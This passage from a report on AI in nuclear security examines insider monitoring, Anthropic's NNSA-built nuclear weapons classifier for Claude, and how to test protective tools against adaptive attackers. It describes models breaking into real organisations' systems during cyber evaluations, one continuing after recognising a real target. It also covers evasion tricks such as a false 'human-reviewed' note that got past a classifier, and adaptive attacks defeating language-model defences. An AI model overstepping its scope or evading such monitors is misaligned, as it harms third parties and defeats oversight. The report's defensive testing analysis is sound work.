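- Gelman and colleagues list resentment towards an employer among the characteristics of people who become insiders deliberately. A false accusation could create that resentment, although they cite no measurement of how often it does.
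- Collecting too much can bury important alerts among trivial ones.
- A store of private information can leak. Managers at the clothing company H&M in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which became visible across the company by accident, and a German regulator fined it about €35 million. At a nuclear site, such notes could help someone to blackmail an employee.

Some misuse harms staff without weakening security. Timing how long people spend away from their desks, for example, may neither catch thieves nor make theft easier, but it is still intrusive and may be illegal. An operator who counts only the net effect on security would ignore this harm, so operators need to consider harm to staff separately.

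Telling employees about the monitoring is one way to reduce the harm. New York requires employers to give notice, and so does a Maine law enacted in 2026. Gelman and colleagues think that notice may also make careless employees more careful and push malicious ones towards other methods, such as removable drives. This helps if the site has already blocked removable drives, but otherwise the warning may move the theft to a method the monitor does not cover. Their review has no empirical evidence on the effect of notice, and they call for research on it. A site can tell staff what it collects, why, and how to contest an alert, without revealing the exact thresholds.

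### How much should a site keep secret?

Restricting access reduces misuse, but it also keeps out people who might find a fault, which benefits suppliers with poor products. Outside researchers can't judge whether a tool works if they can't see what it is supposed to detect, and an employee flagged by the software can't show that it made a mistake without learning why it flagged her.

AI companies face the same obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers find it hard to identify routes to harm, design tests for dangerous capabilities and decide how much risk is too much, because so much information about threats and facility weaknesses is sensitive or classified. Governments can share selected indicators with a company, as happened with the weapons-query classifier for Claude, but the public then has to trust much of the result without being able to check it.

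There is also a serious argument for more secrecy. The Forum points out that openness about nuclear facilities may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them by hand. A model can now combine them. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that states may need to discuss how much to publish. But regulators release environmental and safety documents so that residents and independent experts can check them, and withdrawing a whole document to hide one drawing would stop that checking without recovering the copies people have already made.

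An operator can avoid some of the conflict by deciding separately who should see each kind of information. A published false-alarm rate helps outsiders judge a tool and gives a thief little idea of how to evade it. The same is true of the design of the tests and the number of employees who successfully contested an alert. A list of the intrusions that the tool missed would help both outsiders and thieves, so it should go only to vetted outside testers. Almost nobody needs to see the simulator's ranking of the site's weakest routes.

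Researchers without clearance can also test the software on an invented plant. This may expose errors in the program's calculations, but not errors in the real plant's data, such as an incorrectly recorded door or an outdated patrol time. Reviewers need access to the real data to find those, and preferably should not report to the manager who bought the tool. Each reviewer could also misuse what they learn, so the operator should put them through the same four steps as everyone else.

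The risk of sharing a detail also depends on how easily the site could recover if it leaked. An operator can change an alert threshold in an afternoon, so letting five outside testers see it is a small risk. The operator should be much slower to share details of a vault's weaknesses, because it cannot move the vault.

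## What does the nuclear weapons classifier for Claude show about checking a safeguard?

Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier sorts conversations with Claude, the company's language model, into harmless and concerning ones. A US government agency helped build and check it, and Anthropic published some of the results. The case shows how far anyone can check a safeguard when much of the evidence is secret.

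### How the agency and the company built it

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. In April 2024, its experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as adversaries to try to get dangerous information out of the model. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose what the testers found.

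After a year of this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead:

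1. The NNSA supplied example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, a spokesperson told FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

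This arrangement let people who know far more about weapons than the developer check its classifier. But the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples the test was based on. If its experts overlooked some way of asking for help with a weapon, the classifier would probably miss it and the test would not reveal the gap. A second group of specialists who wrote prompts without seeing the indicators would be more likely to find it.

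### What 300 prompts can establish

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 with a headline accuracy of 96%. According to Anthropic's technical account, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described that 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and Axios later published a correction.

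The three percentages reveal roughly what was in the test. Let h be the share of prompts that were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so:

0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. The published figures would fit a set of 315 prompts, 230 harmful and 85 harmless, with the classifier missing 12 of the harmful ones. These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, but the real ones can't be very different if the total was just over 300.

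The classifier missed 12 of 230 harmful prompts, so its true miss rate could be roughly 3% to 9%, at 95% confidence. It flagged none of the 85 harmless prompts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it may seem because it comes from fewer prompts. To show with the same confidence that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false flags.

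Even these ranges are too narrow if the prompts resemble each other. Suppose Anthropic had made ten variants of each of 23 harmful examples. A classifier that misclassified one example might miss all ten of its variants, so the 230 prompts would provide little more information than the original 23.

Anthropic refined the classifier repeatedly, and Axios reported that it used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic does not say whether the final scores came from new prompts that had played no part in the earlier rounds. If some prompts were used for both, the scores would partly reflect how well the developers had corrected known mistakes.

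The test also can't show what share of flags would be correct in real use. Almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but hardly any real conversations are, so the problem is the same as looking for one insider among 5,000 employees. A perfect score on 85 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of either 0.1% or 3%. If ten in every 100,000 people who ask Claude about nuclear matters want help with a weapon, about 9% of flags would be correct at the lower rate, but only 0.3% at the higher one.

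### What happened in real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, monitoring an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic. That percentage affects how many harmful conversations are flagged as much as the detection rate does. If Anthropic monitored a random 10% of conversations, the classifier would flag only about 9.5% of the harmful ones. Someone who had 20 such conversations would still have about an 86% chance of at least one flag, if each was equally and independently likely to be caught. But if Anthropic always monitored the same 10% of accounts, a person using one of the other accounts could continue for months without being flagged.

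The classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, because events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these false positives with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that the conversations were harmless.

A second stage like this can make the first far more useful, but it can also discard real threats, such as when someone presents a weapons question as curiosity about current events. Anthropic published no error rate for the second stage, so the 94.8% detection rate describes only the first. If the second stage kept 95% of the harmful conversations that reached it, the two together would detect about 90% (0.948 × 0.95).

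The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know about it. This is a fairly good test of a monitor because the testers couldn't adapt their prompts to it. However, their prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic didn't report how many they sent or how many the classifier missed. The company called the deployment effective without publishing a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of real misuse attempts it had confirmed.

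False flags are much easier to count than misses, because reviewers see every flag but not the harmful conversations that go unflagged. If only one in 10,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, finding them by random sampling would take enormous effort. Anthropic could instead turn its accidental test into a regular one. Testers could plant 200 harmful queries in live traffic, some obvious and some disguised, and record how many reached a human reviewer. This would measure the combined effect of the classifier, the second tool and the limited coverage.

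### Changes up to late 2026

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This is not evidence that any other company has adopted it. A developer that adopted the tool would have to repeat the tests, because its users may ask different questions, in different languages, and its software may handle long conversations differently.

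The partnership came into doubt in 2026. In February, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The dispute was still going on in June, when parts of the National Security Agency, which is separate from the NNSA, lost access to one of Anthropic's models, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

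Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, since it runs on the company's own traffic. Updating it would be harder because the indicators came from a year of tests on Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet, and someone with access to classified knowledge has to judge whether they still suit much more capable models. Any safeguard that depends on an outside expert needs a plan for maintaining it if the expert leaves.

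Anthropic's published model evaluations have changed too. In February 2026, the table of contents of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. In July, the table of contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section. Anthropic may still be testing for nuclear risks and running the classifier without publishing that work. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company advertised in July for an analyst to work on radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic evidently still wanted people to handle such cases, though the advertisement doesn't show how well the classifier works.

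### The safeguard's own risks

The indicators describe what US weapons experts regard as warning signs, so someone who obtained the list could phrase questions to avoid them. Sharing the list with more developers would protect more models, but would also give a thief more companies to steal it from. There is no public evidence of a leak. The agency presumably removed the most sensitive details before sharing the list, so a leak would be more likely to weaken the classifier than to reveal a weapons secret.

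Users might also work out some of the indicators by watching how the system responds. That depends on whether the classifier blocks conversations or only monitors them. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) describes blocking, while Anthropic describes monitoring. Blocking stops a dangerous answer but shows the user which question triggered the block. Silent monitoring gives the user no such clue, but a dangerous answer may reach them before anyone reviews the flag, unless Claude itself refuses.

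Evasion is a more immediate concern. Anthropic admits that its test prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but a person who expects monitoring has good reason to disguise their intent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes serious weaknesses that government testers found in other Anthropic classifiers. In one case, adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text let it evade detection entirely. Anthropic says it has fixed that flaw. It does not name the nuclear classifier among those affected, but the finding is a good reason to test that classifier with the same trick. Someone who fails with Claude can also turn to an open-weight model, where nobody is monitoring.

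The classifier could also interfere with legitimate work. If the 85 harmless prompts were divided evenly between engineering, medicine, policy and history, about 21 would be about engineering. Even with no false flags among those 21, the classifier could still wrongly flag up to 13% of engineering students' prompts. Anthropic suggested from its results that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but there were too few prompts to support that claim. A wrongly flagged student loses some privacy if the classifier is used only for monitoring, and also loses the answer if it is used for blocking.

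Finally, the partnership brings a private company closer to government secrets. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, mentions experts who fear that hiring weapons specialists to build safeguards gives AI tools information about weapons, even if developers instruct the tools not to use it. The NNSA reduces this risk by releasing indicators instead of the knowledge behind them. Outsiders cannot tell how well the NNSA separated the indicators from that knowledge, or whether Anthropic keeps the indicators out of Claude's training data.

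### Does the classifier address a real danger?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, told WIRED that the project amounted to security theatre. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, the NNSA's failure to extract any would show only that the model lacked the knowledge, not that the agency's questions were thorough. A classifier based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would then be a poor safeguard. She also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to sensitive government data.

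Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building protections against risks before they arrive, as it did with the classifier. It said working with the NNSA allowed it to assess the risks properly and create safeguards against misuse.

The reply reasonably defends building the classifier early, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's point about the tests. Anthropic can't easily address that point in public while the red-teaming results remain secret. Her premise is wrong if the NNSA obtained worrying answers from Claude, but if it obtained none, she is right that this alone is little evidence of how complete the indicators are.

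Her argument is weaker as a case against having any classifier. The classifier examines what a person asks for, so it could reveal someone's intentions even if Claude knew nothing useful. Keeping classified documents out of the training data also doesn't ensure that a model can't produce something sensitive. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recalls that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information alone, and the government classified his work. A paper design is still far from a weapon, which also requires material that states guard closely.

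The disagreement is largely about how much Claude adds to what a person could do without it. Experts with security clearances could measure this by comparing groups with and without Claude. A high detection rate and a 5% miss rate both matter much more if Claude adds a lot than if it adds almost nothing.

### Which claims can outsiders verify?

| Claim | Public support | What would allow an outside check |
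|---|---|---|
| The NNSA tested Claude | An NNSA official commented publicly on the testing | Already confirmed by both parties |
| 94.8% detection and no false flags in the test | Anthropic's figures, with labels checked by the NNSA | A new test by cleared experts who did not help to build the classifier |
| It works on real conversations | Anthropic's description and a few examples | The share of traffic covered, the number of flags and how many proved correct |
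| Other companies can easily use it | A statement by Anthropic's spokesperson | Test results from another developer |
| It makes weapons misuse less likely | Anthropic's reasoning | A comparison of what people can do with and without the safeguard |

Outsiders can confirm that the three test percentages are consistent with each other, but they can't check whether the prompts were realistic. The people best able to judge that helped build the classifier.

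As with tools at a nuclear site, Anthropic could publish the classifier's error rates and number of flags, but show the indicators and missed prompts only to an outside reviewer with security clearance. It already publicises some of the misuse it stops, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

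## How should a tool be tested before a site relies on it?

Anthropic and the NNSA scored their classifier on clear examples of harmful and harmless requests, but people with something to hide will not write clear examples. A protective tool needs tests that get harder in stages, from ordinary conditions to opponents who know how it works. One workable sequence has seven steps:

1. State which attackers the tool must withstand and how well it must perform.
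2. Measure the existing system in the same terms.
3. Test the tool in ordinary conditions, including bad weather and broken equipment.
4. Let attackers who know about the tool adapt their methods to defeat it.
5. Test the whole site, with its usual operators and guards.
6. Run the tool on live data without letting it act.
7. Put it into use, monitor it and retest after every change.

If the tool fails a step, the developer changes it, and testing resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect.

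### Setting the requirement and the baseline

Before anyone tests a tool, the site should write down what the tool must achieve. For example, a site that wants video software to monitor its fence might require it to detect at least 95% of people who reach the fence, alert an operator within five seconds and raise no more than ten false alarms a day. If the site sets these requirements after a product has detected only 88% of people, staff are likely to find reasons to accept 88%.

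The description of the attacker has to be just as specific. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents that browse the web, gives a good example. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one fixed attack. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and which rules it applies, but not the model's weights, and can try an attack on the defended agent and revise it for up to ten rounds. A site can describe its own attackers by what they know and how much they can rehearse:

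| Attacker | Knowledge | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Trespasser | There are cameras | None |
| Prepared outsider | The product's name and manual | Weeks with a purchased copy |
| Alarm-station operator | The threshold and the usual false alarms | Months of watching the real tool |

Ten rounds would be far too few to represent the operator.

To measure the baseline, the site can send test intruders past the old sensors and the new software at the same time. Suppose that in 200 attempts the old sensors detect 170, the software detects 184, and 158 are detected by both. The old sensors then caught 12 attempts that the software missed. The site would lose those 12 detections if it replaced the old sensors. Keeping both systems would raise the total to 196, but the site would have to deal with false alarms from both.

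Tests in ordinary conditions should include fog, low sun, deer, a dirty lens and a camera that has stopped working. The specialist mentioned earlier, who had tested commercial video analytics, told Baweja and colleagues that some features were straightforward to test but detection rates were not. The published account doesn't include product names or scores. Part of the difficulty is probably that each product has its own threshold for raising an alarm, which makes products hard to compare. If one detects 96% of intruders with 40 false alarms a day and another detects 90% with four, neither is clearly better. The tester can adjust the thresholds so that each product gives ten false alarms a day, then compare their detection rates.

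### How many successful trials are enough?

If software detects exactly 95% of intruders and the trials are independent, its chance of detecting n intruders in a row is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 intruders:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

Detections in all 59 of 59 independent trials support a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, because software with a lower true rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. For any required rate r, the number of trials needed without a miss, at the same confidence level, is the smallest whole number that is at least ln(0.05) / ln(r). A longer test can allow one miss.

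| Required detection rate | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The longer test is fairer to good products. Software that detects 99% of intruders has a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss, but a 76% chance of passing a test of 93 trials with one miss allowed. The tester has to choose one of the two tests in advance. Even if a supplier's software detected only 95% of intruders, a supplier who could repeat the 59-trial test ten times and report the best result would have about a 39% chance of reporting a perfect score.

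Independent trials are hard to achieve. If the same person in the same coat walks the same route 59 times on one dry evening, the site learns little more than it would from a few walks. Testers should vary the people, clothing, hours, weather and stretches of fence.

The result also covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. If 50 of the 59 test intruders walk and nine crawl, the nine detections support a detection rate of only about 72% for crawling. The test gives no detection rate for methods nobody tried, which a real attacker will look for.

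### Why random noise is no substitute for an adaptive attacker

Developers sometimes add random noise to a model's inputs and report that the model still works. This is a sensible way to check how the model performs with a poor sensor, but it is a very weak test of security.

The simple image model described earlier shows why. Changing each of its 10,000 pixels by 0.005 in the worst direction cut an intruder's score by 5, from 6 to 1, well below the alert threshold of 3. If each pixel instead changes by 0.005 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out. With pixel weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the typical shift in the score is:

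0.1 × 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.05

A tester could run millions of random trials, never see the score fall below 3, and wrongly conclude that changes of this size are harmless.

The adversary's changes are 100 times as effective as random ones, and 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the gap typically grows with this square root for classifiers that add up weighted inputs. They extended the result to more complicated classifiers whose boundary between categories is nearly flat close to the input, and their experiments on image-recognition networks agreed with the predictions. For an image with a million pixels, the factor would be about 1,000.

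A fixed collection of known attacks is a better test than noise, but it can mislead in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences tried to keep a model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. A standard set of attacks got past them as rarely as 1% of the time, while a search program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

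Software that detects people on camera has the same problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested defences against patches, which are patterns that can hide a person from the software. They used 94 types of patch and scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed people and false detections. The score averaged 31 without a defence and 77 with the best defence, which fell to 56 in its worst case. Another defence averaged 57 but fell to 6 in its worst case. They also found that attacks adapted to the defences could substantially bypass them.

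The defence that located patches most accurately was not the one that best restored the detection of people, so a tester of camera software should measure how many people it detects rather than how many patches it finds. One of the highest-scoring defences also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a fence alarm.

To run an adaptive test, a site gives an independent team the documentation, a copy of the tool and enough time to fail and try again. The team then tries its best attacks at the real fence, with new people and in different weather. If the developer fixes a weakness, the team attacks the fixed version, because the fix may have created another. The report should include how many people worked on the attack, how long they spent and what access they had.

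How long to test is a matter of judgement. Nasr and colleagues argue against artificially limiting attackers' computing power in tests, since a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware isn't secure. But no site can pay for an unlimited test, and a real attacker might spend years preparing, so it seems reasonable to give the testers better access than the expected attacker would have.

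### Three studies on nuclear data

Three 2025 studies of AI tools that detect attacks on nuclear equipment did not include an adaptive test. *An Efficient Intrusion Detection System for Safeguarding Radiation Detection Systems* (Coolidge, González Sanz and colleagues, 2025) and *Securing Radiation Detection Systems with an Efficient TinyML-Based IDS for Edge Devices* (2025) cover radiation detectors. *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) covers reactor signals.

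| Study | Data | Simulated attacks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolidge and colleagues | 130,000 real radiation readings and 40,000 synthetic ones | False readings, representing denial of service | 98.2% of readings classified correctly |
| *Securing Radiation Detection Systems* | About 150,000 readings derived from public measurements | Six kinds, including false data and network flooding | 99.8% classified correctly |
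| Vasili and colleagues | 71 recordings from Purdue University's research reactor | Old recordings replayed in one to six signals | At least 95% of each replayed signal's duration identified |

In all three, the researchers falsified the equipment's data but did not attack the AI detector itself. The simulated attacker did not know the detector existed and never changed methods to get past it.

Coolidge and colleagues had no recordings of real attacks. They picked out readings that were close to zero or extremely high, then used software to generate 40,000 similar ones. They generated these before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test set contained readings very similar to those the classifier had learned from.

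Attacks made up almost a quarter of the data, which makes the classifier's alerts look more reliable than they would be if attacks were rarer. The classifier caught 98.7% of attacks, and 94.1% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of normal readings. At that rate, if only one reading in 10,000 came from an attack, about one alert in 200 would be correct.

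The team used two readings, of 44 and 66 microsieverts per hour, as models for an attack. The next highest reading was 0.3. But a strong radioactive source would also produce a very high reading. Before using such a tool, a site should carry a real source past the detector and check that the software doesn't classify the alarm as false data.

The second radiation study covers more kinds of attack, but the researchers simulated all six by altering the readings and their upload times, not by attacking a working network. They also applied the alterations to particular groups of similar readings, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the groups. Its 99.8% score shows that it can recognise these alterations, which is much easier than recognising whatever a real intruder might do.

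Vasili and colleagues had better data, which included the noise and gaps of a working reactor. Their tool learns from normal operation to compress nine signals and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so it flags large errors. A second program then calculates how much each signal contributed to the error. In the test, the reactor shut down while the falsified signals repeated the same 20 seconds of steady operation five times over.

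The tool's accuracy depended on its alert threshold. At 0.15, the tool classified 97% of the seconds in normal data correctly, and 96% when a single signal was false. At 0.2, those figures were 98% and 88%. The team could see both effects because it had simulated attacks. According to the paper, a real operator would have to set the threshold from normal data alone.

The six attacks applied the same script to more and more signals, so they were not independent tests. Even six independent successes would support a detection rate of only about 61%. The researchers also left three of the nine signals true in every attack so that the tool could notice that they contradicted the false ones. An adaptive test would let the attacker study the tool and falsify any signal within the attacker's level of access.

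### Where can anyone run such tests?

Researchers can test a tool on a simulator of a fictional plant, since few real plants would let them attack live systems and publishing the results could expose real weaknesses. Rahandini and Busquim e Silva describe one such simulator, Asherah, in *Improving Computer Security Anomaly Detection Techniques through Coordinated Research Projects*. The University of São Paulo built it, and it came out of an IAEA project begun in 2016 with 17 organisations from 13 countries. Researchers can stage cyberattacks on it, follow the effects through the plant and collect data for training and testing detectors. Research institutes can request it through their national authorities. The IAEA began a second project in 2023, on radiation detectors, and it supported both of the radiation studies above.

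The 15 specialists consulted by Baweja and colleagues proposed a physical testbed as well as a simulator, because a simulator can't reproduce a muddy camera or a tired guard. The specialists came from four US national laboratories and were advising the NNSA office that works with other countries on nuclear security. Of the six most promising activities for the office, testing methods for particular uses ranked first and realistic test scenarios second.

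The testbed was only a suggestion in September 2025. It would run standard tests on cameras, video analytics, access control and other AI systems to check how well and how reliably they work, and how an adversary might use them. Foreign partners could watch the methods in use, reactor vendors could try out their systems, and regulators might use the testbed to evaluate AI in licence applications.

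The specialists did not want the office to certify products, and one said that its testing should not produce "a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". Buyers would have more work to do because they would get a method but no ranking. This is still probably the right choice, because a product that passes at a desert test site may fail in a Finnish winter, and a certificate could discourage buyers from checking for themselves.

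The proposed measures of success are less convincing as tests of security. They include faster responses, but also fewer staff hours spent on monitoring and cheaper training. Saving staff hours doesn't show that a site is secure, because a tool that discarded every alarm would save them too. Savings are worth measuring only once the site has shown that detection and response are at least as good as before.

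### Keeping the test from causing harm

Testing can endanger other people's systems, particularly when the tool being tested is an AI agent or the testers use one as the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains which of the company's precautions failed.

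Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of old records. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

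The test environment should be cut off from outside networks, because telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it. Before each test and after any change, someone who did not build the environment should check its isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from every machine in it. At a nuclear site, the test system should hold invented data and have no connection to plant equipment. If a supplier runs the test, the contract should specify who checks the isolation, so that neither side assumes the other has done it.

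Monitoring also has to cover every run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. Someone who read the records of 100 runs chosen at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding one of the six. Software can check every run for unexpected connections during the test, using network records that the agent can't alter. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet routes beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

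Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, before it knew how many runs were involved. It identified all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that the company also temporarily halted AI training.

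A site can make most of these decisions in advance. Any unexpected outside connection should cut off the test automatically, and one named person on duty should have the authority to stop everything else without asking a manager. The procedure should also preserve the records and list whom to call.

The agent's own judgement cannot be relied on to stop it. One of the models recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, while the newest stopped when it realised this. Anthropic is hopeful about the difference but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also suggests that clearer instructions about scope would probably have prevented the problem. That may be right, but GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation, which is a reason not to depend on instructions alone.

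### Testing the site with its staff

A tool that has passed the adaptive test still has to work with the people who use it. The site could arrange 40 mock intrusions over two months, without telling the alarm operators when to expect them. A controller has to know about each one, so that nobody gets hurt and enough guards remain free for a real attack.

Suppose that in a test with 40 intruders, the software raises an alert for 38, operators recognise 34 of the alerts as real, and guards arrive in time for 29. The software's detection rate is 95%, but the site intercepts only 72.5% of intruders. If guards using the old system arrived in time for 31 of 40, the site has no evidence that better detection has improved security, though a difference of two could easily be luck. The number of false alarms and the time operators need to understand an alert are likely places to look for the cause.

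The trial should last long enough for people to get used to the tool, because operators may check its output carefully in the first week and hardly at all in the eighth. Testers can measure this change by planting errors in the output. If operators notice 16 of 20 errors at the start and seven of 20 at the end, they have begun to trust the tool too much. Testers should also switch the tool off without warning to see whether staff can still do the job without it.

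One specialist suggested using scenarios to compare AI with people and find tasks where AI adds little or hinders the work. The same trials could also test people working with AI, since they may do worse than either people or AI alone.

### Running the tool silently

In the next step, often called shadow mode, the site connects the tool to live data but doesn't let it raise an alarm, open a door or discard anything. Staff continue to use the old system, and the tool's outputs go to a separate log.

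Silent running is the best way to count false alarms, because the tool receives everything the site produces, including birds, deliveries and maintenance crews. The trial needs to be long enough to reveal rare problems. A problem that occurs on average once every 30 days has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a 30-day trial, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 90 days. Software that monitors outdoor areas may need a full year of testing to cover the seasons. Sandia's 28 hours of nuisance-alarm data, mentioned earlier, would not be enough on its own.

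The site will probably face no real attackers, so the log can't show how many the tool would miss. The site therefore has to keep sending in test intruders. It also has to control who can read the log, because an insider could misuse it.

When the results are good enough, the site can let the tool act in one low-risk area first, with the old system still running.

### Monitoring and retesting

Regular planted tests can reveal a decline in detection that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the site runs 20 planted tests each month and investigates whenever the tool misses three or more. If the true detection rate is still 97%, this rule will cause a needless investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate has fallen to 85%, the site has a 60% chance of finding out in the first month and an 84% chance within two.

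The tool needs new tests after a change to its model or threshold, a new camera, a different lighting system, a building that blocks part of the view or a cut in the number of operators. Suppliers may update software remotely, so the contract should forbid updates without notice and let the site refuse any update it has not yet tested.

After a small update, the site can begin by replaying stored recordings from earlier tests and comparing the results. This takes hours instead of weeks and exposes anything that the new version has broken. The site still needs to run the adaptive test, because the old attacks were designed for the old version. Attackers also learn, so the site should repeat the adaptive test from time to time even if the tool has not changed, and immediately if someone publishes a way to defeat the tool. While waiting for the results, staff can return to the previous version,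 or to the old sensors if the previous version has the same weakness.

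## Which rules and frameworks apply, and what do they leave out?

A site has to carry out tests like these only if a law, a licence or a contract requires them. The binding rules on nuclear security set general duties and rarely mention AI. Most of the documents that do mention AI are voluntary, so someone who wants to sell an alarm filter to a nuclear site does not have to follow their more specific advice.

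### What binds a state and a site

Treaties bind states, which then pass laws that bind operators. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025), written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), reviews the treaties. Nilsson directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011.

The central treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. As adopted in 1979, it required states to protect nuclear material only during international transport. An amendment approved in 2005 extended that duty to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. Nilsson counts 165 parties to the Convention and 137 to the amendment, so 28 states have accepted only the older duties. Neither text covers sealed radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals. UN Security Council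 Resolution 1540 (2004) also obliges every UN member to account for nuclear material and protect it physically.

The amendment sets out 12 principles for a national security system. One gives the licence holder the prime responsibility for protecting the site, so an operator who buys a faulty alarm filter can't pass that responsibility to the supplier. Nilsson considers three others especially relevant to AI:

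- States should base protection on their evaluation of the threat, which now has to include people who attack AI tools or use AI themselves.
- Sites should have several layers of protection, so they should not depend on a single model.
- Operators need quality assurance, which for an AI tool would include evidence that it works and that nobody has altered it.

These principles set goals without explaining how to reach them. The treaty has no specific requirements for IT security, let alone for AI.

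National rules are more detailed. In the United States, section 73.54 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations requires nuclear power plants to protect the computers that perform security functions against cyberattacks, up to and including the design basis threat. The rule covers a computer that filters fence alarms whether or not the filter uses AI, but it doesn't specify how the operator should check an AI model for a backdoor.

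### The IAEA's guidance and its unfinished work on AI

The IAEA publishes its security guidance in the Nuclear Security Series. Nilsson counts 48 documents in the series since 2006. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for states, regulators and operators, not software developers. A state can make it legally binding by writing it into law or a licence, and a buyer can write it into a contract.

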